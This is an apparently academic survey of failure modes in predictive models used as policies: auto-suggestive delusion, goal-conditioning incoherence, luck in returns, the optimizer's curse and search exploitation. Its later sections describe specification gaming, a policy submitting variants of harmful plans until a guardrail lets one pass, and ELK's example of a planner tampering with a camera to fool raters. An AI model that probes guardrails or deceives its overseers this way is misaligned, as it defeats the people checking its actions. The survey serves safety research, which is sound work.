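Vuorio and colleagues developed a method that needs no expert to answer questions during training. The imitator first explores the environment, and the developer trains an inference model to infer the hidden fact from the resulting data. Since the imitator's actions contain no information about the fact, the model's inferences depend on outcomes. The developer then uses the inference model to estimate the fact behind each of the expert's records, and trains a policy that takes the estimate as an input. When the policy is used, the inference model updates the estimate as results come in. On several simulated control tasks, the method did better than plain cloning and than inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the expert's goals.

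They also prove that the correct policy can be learned from demonstrations alone, but only under strong assumptions. The hidden fact must stay constant within each demonstration, and there must be infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations, each covering every combination of situation and action infinitely often. A learner could then measure how the environment behaves in each demonstration separately. No real dataset comes near these conditions.

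Even a correct policy needs time to infer what the expert knew from the start. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that an imitator trained on its own experience can match the expert's average performance over a long run, provided that later observations reveal the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. The second condition fails if, for example, a car detects ice only by skidding off a bridge, because it can't recover from that mistake.

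The expert may also be unaware of some hidden influences. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes information the expert used from noise that affected both situations and actions without the expert seeing it. Such noise could mislead even an imitator that had learned everything the expert knew.

### The padlock experiment

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* tested whether training a model on its own games removes the delusion. The game is a padlock with 15 on/off switches. They start in random positions, the player flips one switch per move, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten positions in the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. The expert knows the whole code and needs at most 15 moves.

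A model trained on the expert's games can learn the ten fixed positions but has to guess the other five. It also learns that whenever the expert flips one of those five switches, the new position is correct. So when the model flips them itself, it should predict that the lock will open, even if its guess is wrong.

The researchers trained a small transformer on the expert's games, let it play, and fine-tuned it on the results, with failed attempts marked as failures. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability, which is zero when the two match. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch on random moves, for as many steps as the first model's two training stages combined.

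| Training | Delusion measure | Accuracy in finding the code |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random moves, from scratch | – | 0.05% |

Fine-tuning reduced the delusion measure to about an eighth of its earlier value, but the model was hardly better at opening the lock. It couldn't have learned the last five positions, which differ from game to game. A player who realised the lock was still shut could have gone back and tried other combinations, but there is little sign in the accuracy figures that the model did this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training a model on its own games corrects its forecasts, but much weaker evidence that it improves the model's choice of actions.

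The comparison with random moves supports the usual order of training, in which a model learns most of the task from demonstrations and then corrects its forecasts with a limited amount of its own experience. However, the comparison favours demonstrations, because random moves seldom open a lock with 32,768 possible settings and so provide few successes to learn from.

The fine-tuning used no expert, so it takes much less human effort than counterfactual teaching. But it relied on feedback from the game about whether the lock had opened. A model that makes up a reference in an essay gets no such feedback unless somebody checks the reference.

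### A possible cause of hallucination

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating false things fluently and with apparent confidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* suggests that auto-suggestive delusion may contribute. Suppose a user asks who wrote a certain paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote the training text had often looked at the paper before naming its author, so a name in that text was good evidence of who the author was. The model then treats its own guess as if one of those people had written it, and goes on to describe Maxwell's other work.

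Ortega and colleagues treat the user's words as observations and the model's own words as interventions, so the factors for the model's own words should drop out. They expect dropping them to make little difference when the conversation is rich in information about the facts, and a large difference when it is ambiguous. They also warn that adding a model's output to its next round of training data would confirm any delusions it already had.

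In an early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When the researchers presented the claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The models had the knowledge to avoid many of these claims, so something about having already answered must have led to them. The delusion theory predicts this, but a model that had learned to defend its answers would behave the same way.

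More recent experiments vary who appears to have made a statement. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models that do not reason before answering, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower (in relative terms) when the error was in the model's reply. This is the opposite of what we should want when the user is informed and the model is not, because the user's statement then deserves more trust. But some of the errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, involved no fact that a user could know and the model could not.

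Tsui attributes the gap to the examples used to fine-tune chat models, which almost never show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced the gap by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% on average, without any training. Models trained to reason before answering showed little or no gap. The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When a user's message contained errors that the models themselves had made and left uncorrected, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

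In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether a model takes its own choice as evidence. They asked models to pick a city's correct latitude from two options, then to give a final answer, in some cases after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% of the time when they showed it. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see, even though that answer contained no information about the city that the model couldn't have worked out again.

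The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. This fits the delusion theory if the model treats an answer as evidence of what the speaker knows, but it would also happen if the model had learned from human text to stick to what it has said. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, also showed the bias, so reasoning does not always remove it.

In a study of long tasks, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, and inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. They scored each update separately, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. Models that answered directly made more mistakes after seeing the false totals, but Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

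Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or they may have escaped the effect because they did not look back at their earlier answers while reasoning. Deleting the history also helped the models that do not reason. The prompt contained everything needed for the task, so the false totals could not have misled the models about a hidden fact in the world. But they could be evidence that the writer was careless, and a careless writer's next total is likely to be wrong too. If so, the hidden variable is the competence of whoever is acting, which brings the case close to predictor-policy incoherence.

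*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements on factual writing. In long answers from the smallest Qwen3 model tested, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. This larger model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one, which implies about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim, so difficult topics do not fully explain it.

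Chakrabarti also tested an intervention that compared the writing model's predictions with those of a stronger model. Where the two disagreed sharply, the program moved probability away from words on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The result shows that what happens during generation affects later errors, but the method is not a practical remedy because it needs a better model. Right after a fabrication, the writing model's uncertainty dropped back within about one word, while its disagreement with the stronger model lasted longer. A deluded model would behave like this, but fluent text also makes the next word easier to predict, whether or not the text is true. Chakrabarti attributes the effect to sampling, which commits the model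 to one risky word that all later words build on. The experiments covered only models with reasoning turned off.

Other accounts of hallucination only partly compete with the delusion theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because some facts are impossible to distinguish from falsehoods in the training data, and because most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. This explains the first false statement but not why more should follow. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that later ones follow because a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens a learned association between word sequences. Association alone would have the same effect whoever made the statement, so it doesn't easily account for the findings of Tsui and of Kumaran and colleagues.

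The experiments show that a language model's own errors can cause further errors, and that it matters whether the model or somebody else appears to have made them. Auto-suggestive delusion is still a conjectured explanation, because none of these experiments varied what the writers of the training text knew. A direct test would train one model on text by people who had looked up the facts and another on text by people who were guessing, then compare how firmly each model sticks to its own guesses. The padlock experiment had a known hidden fact, but it used a small transformer and a game, and its authors list full-scale language models as the next step.

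## When a model asks what successful agents did

A goal-conditioned policy can choose badly even when the model predicts the recorded agents perfectly and the records leave nothing out, which rules out auto-suggestive delusions. The policy chooses actions that agents took in runs that ended well. Which actions those are depends on how the agents played the rest of the run and on how lucky they were. A model that copies an action may play the later steps much better than they did, and it cannot reproduce their luck.

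### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned goal conditioning into a sequence prediction task. They rewrote each recorded run as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, situation and action. The return-to-go is the total reward the agent collected from that step to the end of the run. Because the return-to-go comes before the action, a transformer trained on these sequences learns which actions went with high or low totals. To use the model, a developer enters a target return, such as an expert's score. The model predicts an action, a program carries it out and subtracts any reward from the target, and the cycle repeats.

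In their simplest example, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a small network, where each step before the goal subtracted one point. When they asked for the highest possible return at each node, the model produced shortest paths. On a standard set of simulated walking tasks, where an expert scores 100, their method averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning, a strong reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets, averaged 63.9, and plain cloning averaged 46.4.

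Much of the Decision Transformer's advantage over cloning may come from ignoring bad runs. Chen and colleagues found that cloning only the highest-scoring part of the data did about as well as the Decision Transformer on most of the walking tasks. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) report in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that throwing out poor runs and cloning the rest matches or beats it when rewards are sparse.

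### What conditioning on success does to a policy

Suppose each run either succeeds or fails. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the recorded agents go on to succeed after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) their overall probability of success from s. If π is the agents' policy and π₊ is that policy conditioned on success, the earlier formula for goal conditioning becomes

π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

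An action that succeeds twice as often as average therefore becomes twice as likely, and an action the agents never took keeps a probability of zero.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that using this formula in every situation never lowers the success rate, even when the environment is random. But the increase may be very small. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the recorded agents chose between them by tossing a coin. The formula raises the probability of choosing the better action from 50% to 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always taking the better action would give 50.5%. If the developer kept repeating the update on data from the latest policy, it would take about 110 rounds for the policy to choose the better action 90% of the time.

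Developers of language models use the same update when they sample many answers, keep those that pass a check and fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning only approximates the formula. For text, Russo proves that the fine-tuned model's success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess prediction loss over a whole answer. An excess of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

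### Good first moves with bad follow-ups

Q(s, a) is the success rate when the recorded agents also make all the later choices. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* uses a card game to show why this matters. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses later. Every other sequence loses.

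Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond they win a quarter of the time, because they have to pick two more diamonds by chance. After a first heart they win half the time. Their overall success rate is 3/8, so

P(diamond first | win) = ½ × ¼ ÷ ⅜ = ⅓.

This prediction is correct, since two-thirds of the random players who won had started with a heart. But unlike the random players, the conditioned model always follows a first diamond with two more, because none of the winners followed a first diamond with a heart. It would therefore always win after a first diamond, yet it starts with a heart two times out of three. If it always took its most likely action instead of sampling, it would start every game with a heart and win only half of them.

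In this mistake, called predictor-policy incoherence, the model chooses an action as if the average agent in the training data would take the later steps. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) explains that goal conditioning favours actions that lead to success when the recorded agents make the later choices, whereas the developer wants actions that lead to success when the model makes those choices. A more accurate predictor would not help, as with auto-suggestive delusions.

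The error also occurs when the records contain a few experts among many weak players. For example, a chess sacrifice might win only if the next five moves are exact. Most amateurs who try it lose, so the records link the sacrifice with losing. A model conditioned on winning will tend to avoid it, even if the model could find all five moves. Here the model's own action leads it to a wrong prediction about how well it will play, rather than about a hidden fact.

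The error gets worse as a strategy needs more good moves. If the card game had ten rounds and required ten diamonds, the conditioned model would start with a diamond in only one game out of 257.

### Retraining on the model's own games

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* proposes training the conditioned model on its own games and then conditioning on winning again, the same remedy as for the padlock. The success rates in the new data reflect the model's own play.

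After the first conditioning, the model plays a diamond first in ⅓ of its games and wins all of these. It wins half of the rest, so its overall success rate is ⅔. Conditioning on success again raises the probability of playing a diamond first to ⅓ × 1 ÷ ⅔ = ½. The table continues the calculation.

| Times conditioned on winning | Probability of a first diamond | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
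| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

*Calculated from the rules of the game.*

The first round makes a first diamond, the better card, less likely, but the success rate still rises because the model plays much better after a diamond. The odds of a first diamond then double with each later round, because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart. In the ten-round version, the probability of a first diamond would reach one half only after nine rounds.

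Karwowski and Douglas prove a result that helps to explain this pattern. If actions have fixed effects, conditioning k times, with retraining in between, gives the same policy as conditioning once with every success probability raised to the power k. In the card game, this amounts to asking which first card a random player chose, given that their sequence of cards won k times in a row. Three diamonds always win, but a sequence starting with a heart wins all k times with probability (½)^k, so its share of the winners shrinks as k grows.

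The convergence theorem in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* shows that this process leads to an optimal policy, one with the highest possible chance of success. It assumes a finite number of situations, actions and steps, and a yes-or-no reward that comes only at the end. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every situation, and each round must condition exactly on success, which would require unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly.

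The proof starts with a one-step game. After k rounds, the probability of an action is proportional to π₀(a) × Q(a)^k, where π₀ is the starting policy and Q(a) is the action's success rate, so the best action eventually takes nearly all the probability. In a longer game, the last choice improves this way first. The success rates for the choice before it then settle at their values under good play, so that choice improves too, and the same argument applies to each earlier choice back to the first.

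The paper measures incoherence by how much conditioning on success would still change the policy:

κ(π) = Σ_s D_KL(π₊(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)).

The theorem implies that κ shrinks to zero in the limit. But a policy with no incoherence can still be poor. For example, a player who always starts with a heart wins half the time, and conditioning on those wins doesn't change the player's policy. Karwowski and Douglas therefore revised the definition to separate coherence from optimality.

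Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove convergence for a broader class of tasks, including ones with rewards along the way. Retraining converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. They credit Štrupl and colleagues with a similar proof in 2022 under somewhat different assumptions. Brun and Sun also give upper bounds on the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value. For a single choice, the bound grows with log(1/ε), though it becomes large if the second-best action is almost as good as the best. For long tasks with discounted rewards, it grows with 1/ε^p, and p can be very large. Retraining may be faster in practice, but the proofs do not show that a few rounds will be enough.

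Ordinary reinforcement learning can do something very similar. Russo shows that if a developer collects new runs after every small training step, training the model to predict the actions in successful runs moves it in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent trained this way keeps updating its estimate of how well it will act in later steps.

### The tic-tac-toe experiment

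*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* tests retraining on tic-tac-toe. The researchers trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games. They then conditioned it on winning and had it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. They fine-tuned the model on these games, then repeated the play and fine-tuning once. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The table gives the results when the model went first, averaged over four runs of the experiment.

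| Stage | Score without conditioning | Score conditioned on winning | Gap between the two policies (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5725 | 0.7125 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.7250 | 0.8225 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.7675 | 0.8325 | 4.63 |

The conditioned model improved in both rounds, as the theory predicts, though most of the gain came in the first. It also improved when it went second, from 0.615 to 0.6825, even though it had gone first in every fine-tuning game. According to the theory, the fine-tuned model without conditioning should play like the earlier conditioned model. The first-round scores, 0.725 and 0.7125, fit this prediction well. In the second round the model reached only 0.7675 instead of the predicted 0.8225, so the fine-tuning was probably incomplete.

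The experiment measures incoherence as the gap between the conditioned and unconditioned policies. This gap fell and then rose above its starting value. That is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. Even in the exact calculation for the card game, the gap at the first card rises from 0.057 to 0.059 before it starts to fall. Play improved in the experiment, but because the gap there didn't keep falling, the results don't show that lower incoherence caused the improvement.

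The improvement has another possible cause. The original dataset listed each possible game once, but random players produce some games more often than others. A particular five-move game, for example, is 24 times as likely as a particular nine-move game. Fine-tuning on real games would therefore also have taught the model how its opponent moves. A control model fine-tuned on random games against the same opponent would have helped to separate the two effects.

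Karwowski and Douglas provide cleaner evidence from 140 small random environments where they could calculate the policies directly. They began with random play and applied four rounds of conditioning. Within each environment, higher returns correlated with lower incoherence (0.978 on average). The environments had at most 122 situations, and Karwowski and Douglas list tests on Decision Transformers as a next step.

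### When the successful agents were lucky

In the card game, winning was the real objective, so an action that won more often deserved a higher probability. When rewards are amounts and a developer asks for a high return, conditioning can favour an action with a poor average. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give an example with two actions. The gamble pays 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, so it pays 1 on average. The safe action always pays 10. If the developer asks for a return of 100, only the gamble has ever produced it, so

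P(gamble | return = 100) = 1.

The model always gambles and earns an average of 1.

Asking for 10 would solve the problem here, but a modest target doesn't always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which a safe action always returns 1 and one of the gambles returns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the random players who received 1, a third had taken that gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, so its average return is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17. More data would not change this, because the training examples with a return of 1 leave out every time the gamble failed.

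Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding the problem. With unlimited data, a goal-conditioned policy reliably reaches its goal if and only if

P(next situation | history, action) = P(next situation | history, action, goal reached).

In other words, learning that an agent reached the goal must reveal nothing about how the environment's random events turned out. This is a stricter standard than Russo's guarantee, under which the policy succeeds at least as often as before but may still fail.

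Their method, ESPER, replaces the return of each run with a quantity that meets the condition. One network sorts the runs into groups, and a second uses the group labels to help predict the next situation. Training penalises the first network if its labels improve the second's predictions, so the labels come to describe what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. ESPER then calculates each group's average return and trains a policy to predict actions given that average. In the gambling game, the groups would be the different actions, and asking for the best average would select the safe action.

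In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where reaching a 128 tile earned a reward of 1, ESPER's best average reward was 0.81. The Decision Transformer's best was 0.57, and the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million frames of data than with 5% of them. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and the competition between its networks can make training unstable.

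Yang and colleagues add that ESPER does not allow for randomness in rewards, and that it may mix two quite different strategies if they have the same average return. Their own method conditions on a learned summary z of the rest of the run. Training requires z to carry no information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and current action give. In the example with two actions, z can include the fact that the agent gambled, but not that it won. To choose an action, the method samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each and conditions the policy on the best. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that meets this requirement achieves the requested returns, but in practice training uses a penalty that enforces the requirement only approximately.

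Russo suggests changing the definition of success instead. The developer scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. Maximising the success rate is then the same as maximising the average return. In the first example, the gamble would count as a success 1% of the time and the safe action 10% of the time. If the recorded agents chose equally often between them, conditioning on success would raise the safe action's probability to 91% and the average return from 5.5 to about 9.2.

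In practice, developers often count a run as a success if its return passes a threshold. Russo tests this on 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. One action reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. Conditioning on success finds the reliable action faster with a fairly high threshold than with the random labels. If the threshold is too high, conditioning favours the erratic actions, because they pass it more often than the reliable one, and the average return falls.

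How much this matters depends on the environment. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the performance of goal-conditioned methods changes continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random, so slight randomness does little harm. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks are nearly deterministic, which helps explain why the problem was easy to miss. In competitive games, good luck may mean facing a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier method that conditions on the worst-case return instead, but calculates that return correctly only if the game itself has no randomness.

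Some recent robot-control systems condition on an estimate of how good each action was instead of on the return that followed. *ALIGN* (2026) describes how the model in *π*0.6* (2025) turns differences between learned scores into positive and negative labels, which the policy takes as an input. A learned score can average over many similar runs, so one lucky outcome has less influence. But the policy then depends on the accuracy of the scores, and an action can get a positive label just because the scoring model overestimated it.

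## When search finds the model's mistakes

Model exploitation is the tendency of a search to pick actions that the model overrates. It gets worse as a program compares more actions, because the chance that at least one of them is badly overrated goes up. This can happen even if the program isn't designed to look for errors.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the case in which the predictions are right on average. Let v be the true value of an action and v̂ the model's prediction of it. Call the action with the highest prediction w, and the action with the highest true value b. Then

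v̂_w − v_w ≥ v̂_b − v_b,

because w has at least as high a prediction as b and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since b does not depend on the predictions. The left-hand side is the amount by which the model overrates the chosen action, so this amount averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever errors can change which action comes first.

Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 predictions will average about 2.5, so the program will overestimate the value of its chosen action by about 2.5 on average. The 2.5 is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives as 5.015. The table also includes Smith and Winkler's results for smaller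 numbers of actions, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), and a figure for 30 actions from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

| Actions compared | Average overestimate of the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Here the error causes only disappointment, because no other action would have been better. The choice itself gets worse when the model predicts the value of some actions more accurately than others. If we add one more action, with a true value of 1 that the model predicts exactly, the program will almost never take it. The chance that all 100 uncertain predictions fall below 1 is about 3 in 100 million, so the program will almost always take an action worth 0 instead.

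Smith and Winkler point out that the overestimate shrinks when the true values are far apart, since the best action is then usually chosen despite the errors. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, because a shared error raises or lowers all the predictions together.

Their remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one knew beforehand. If true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and prediction errors have standard deviation σ, then for normal distributions the corrected estimate is

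m + (v̂ − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, a prediction of 2.5 becomes 1.25. In the example with 100 worthless actions, τ is 0, so every uncertain prediction becomes 0 and the program takes the action worth 1. Ben-Haim asks where the required distributions come from. For a predictive model that chooses actions, σ has to describe the errors on actions that people rarely took, and the records contain the least information about those errors. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, finds that the best method for estimating the winner's value may not be the best for minimising regret about the choice.

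### Gains that exist only in the model

If the errors are pure noise, a developer can get an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen actions will do by splitting the data. One model, trained on the first half, chooses the actions, and another, trained on the second half, predicts their results. The second model's errors are independent of the choice, so they average out.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that checking a policy with a second model fails when both models have the same bias. The paper proves that the overestimate of the policy's benefit can be arbitrarily large even when the models are accurate on held-out data, actions were randomly assigned and the data are split between the models. One cause is regularisation, the standard practice of pulling estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Suppose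 a drug seriously harms elderly patients, but few of them were in its randomised trial. A regularised model will predict only slight harm. If the alternative treatment does moderate harm that has been measured well, a policy that follows the predictions will give elderly patients the drug. A second model trained on similar data will underestimate the harm in the same way, so the check will not reveal the mistake.

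To measure the effect, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. When they evaluated a published algorithm by its published method, the estimated employment gain was about 60%. A more sophisticated version that resampled the data also produced large, stable estimates. Estimates for real refugee data using such methods range from 22% to 75%. Such evaluations are common. In a survey of a decade of papers in *Management Science*, they found 55 that reported improvements from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on a model to estimate the improvement.

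The alternative is to count only the recorded cases in which the old decision happened to match the new policy. If P(a | s) is the known probability with which the old system chose action a in situation s, and y is the recorded outcome, the estimated value of a policy π over n cases is

(1/n) × Σ_i [a_i = π(s_i)] × y_i / P(a_i | s_i),

where the bracket is 1 if the decisions match and 0 if they don't. This needs no prediction of what would have happened otherwise, but it throws away most of the data. If the old system chose at random among 50 cities, only about 2% of the cases would count. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the teams behind the refugee algorithms, one team developed estimates of this kind to establish its gains, so the real programme may well help even though the earlier method could not have shown it.

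Planning several steps ahead gives the search more errors to work with. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, write the distortion as a product. If P_t is the real probability of the step that a run takes at time t, and P̂_t is the model's probability for that step, the model misstates the probability of a whole run under a given policy by the factor

Π_t (P̂_t / P_t).

A model that overstates the chance of each favourable step by 5% will overstate the chance of 20 such steps in a row by a factor of 2.65, and of 50 by a factor of 11.5. A planner selects for runs with good endings, so it tends to pick runs whose chances the model greatly overstates. Hand-written models have the same weakness. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists simulated creatures that learned to swim or walk by gaining free energy from errors in how the simulator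 handled collisions.

### A learned concept as a target

So far, the model has been predicting a quantity that somebody could in principle measure, such as employment. Often the developer wants something that is harder to measure, and trains a model to recognise it from examples. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes such a system under a name that Abram Demski gave it, model-utility learning. It has three parts:

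1. A world model learns from unlabelled data to predict how the world will develop.
2. A classifier learns from labelled examples which sequences of states in the world model are good.
3. A planner follows the strategies whose predicted results the classifier rates most strongly as good.

Steiner objects that the intended concept is only one of many that fit the examples about equally well. A classifier trained on examples of strawberries may learn "strawberry", or it may learn "thing that people would label a strawberry", which includes a convincing plastic one. The two concepts agree on ordinary photographs, so testing the classifier on more such photographs wouldn't reveal which one it had learned.

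Planning tends to favour cases where the concepts disagree. A plan must produce real strawberries to score well where they agree, but it can score well without growing anything where they disagree, and such a plan will often take less effort or be more certain to succeed. This effect adds to the chance errors behind the optimizer's curse.

A learner that found human concepts as natural as people do would need fewer examples, but it could still learn to copy people's mistakes. Steiner illustrates how much naturalness matters by comparing teaching an ancient Roman the word for horse, which takes a little pointing, with teaching the Roman to recognise potassium-40, which takes a great deal of physics. But people mislabel things, so the rule that fits their labels best is "whatever these people would label as good", mistakes included. With enough data the learner will adopt this rule over the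 intended concept, however natural that concept is. Steiner also considers a learner that treats the examples as an attempt to point at something, so that the absence of plastic strawberries counts as evidence against them. That learner must first identify who is doing the pointing, which requires another concept learned from examples.

A guardrail is also a learned concept, and a policy can find its errors by trial and error. Suppose a guardrail fails to block 1 in 1,000 harmful plans, and its errors are independent. A policy that submits variations on a harmful plan until one passes has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000. The measured error rate applies to a single plan that wasn't chosen for its ability to pass the guardrail. For this reason, some researchers have proposed training the guardrail and the policy together.

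### The diamond and the camera

The best-known example of this problem involves a predictor that makes no mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The machines are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system does it. A predictor takes a camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will record. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a planner searches for actions whose video will be rated highly.

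Some action sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks the same in all these cases, so they get the same rating, and a planner may choose tampering if it more reliably produces a good video. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on building sensors that the planner can't find a way around.

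The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't forecast what a covered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers for simple cases in which they understand everything that happened. Two quite different reporters would give those answers:

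- The direct translator looks up where the predictor's internal model places the diamond and puts this into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training case that people judged correctly, so their training loss on those cases is the same. If people misjudged any cases, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the misjudgements. Only the direct translator would report tampering that people can't detect. The example is hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in the training data rules out the human simulator, not that training would always produce it.

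The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later idea that does not use questions. A developer would look for an explanation of why the predicted video shows a diamond in ordinary cases without tampering, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the video in a new case. If the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason, the system would raise an alarm. A harmless but novel way of protecting the diamond might also set off the alarm.

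Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agree that planning directly on a camera predictor is unsafe without access to the information it holds internally. They suggest instead using the predictor to forecast useful observations, such as what will be on a researcher's desk after a year's work on a problem. This gives up the search over actions, and the developer still has to make sure the predictor is forecasting the work of someone trustworthy.

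### Penalising uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of records, can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. Its usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the predicted value of an action according to how uncertain the model is about it:

score(a) = v̂(a) − λu(a).

Here u(a) measures the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true value of every action lies within u(a) of its prediction. With λ = 1, each score is then at most the true value, so the chosen action is worth at least as much as its score. Any other action a scores at least v(a) − 2u(a), which gives

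v(chosen) ≥ v(a) − 2u(a) for every action a.

The policy therefore does nearly as well as the best action whose value the model predicts accurately. It can still choose an overrated action, but then that action's true value is at least as high as the score of every alternative.

Methods differ in what they penalise. Luo and colleagues describe MOPO, which reduces rewards where the world model's predictions are uncertain, and MOReL, which reduces them in regions the records don't cover. Conservative Q-learning, which Chen and colleagues compared with the Decision Transformer, needs no world model. It lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data.

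In the example with 100 uncertain actions and one known action worth 1, let u be 1 for the uncertain actions and 0 for the known one. With λ = 1, the best uncertain action scores about 1.5 on average, so the program usually still chooses it. With λ = 2, it scores about 0.5, and the program usually chooses the known action. The assumption behind the guarantee fails here because normal errors often exceed one standard deviation. The more actions the program compares, the larger λ has to be, but a large λ makes the policy avoid anything unfamiliar, including actions that are better than what people used to do.

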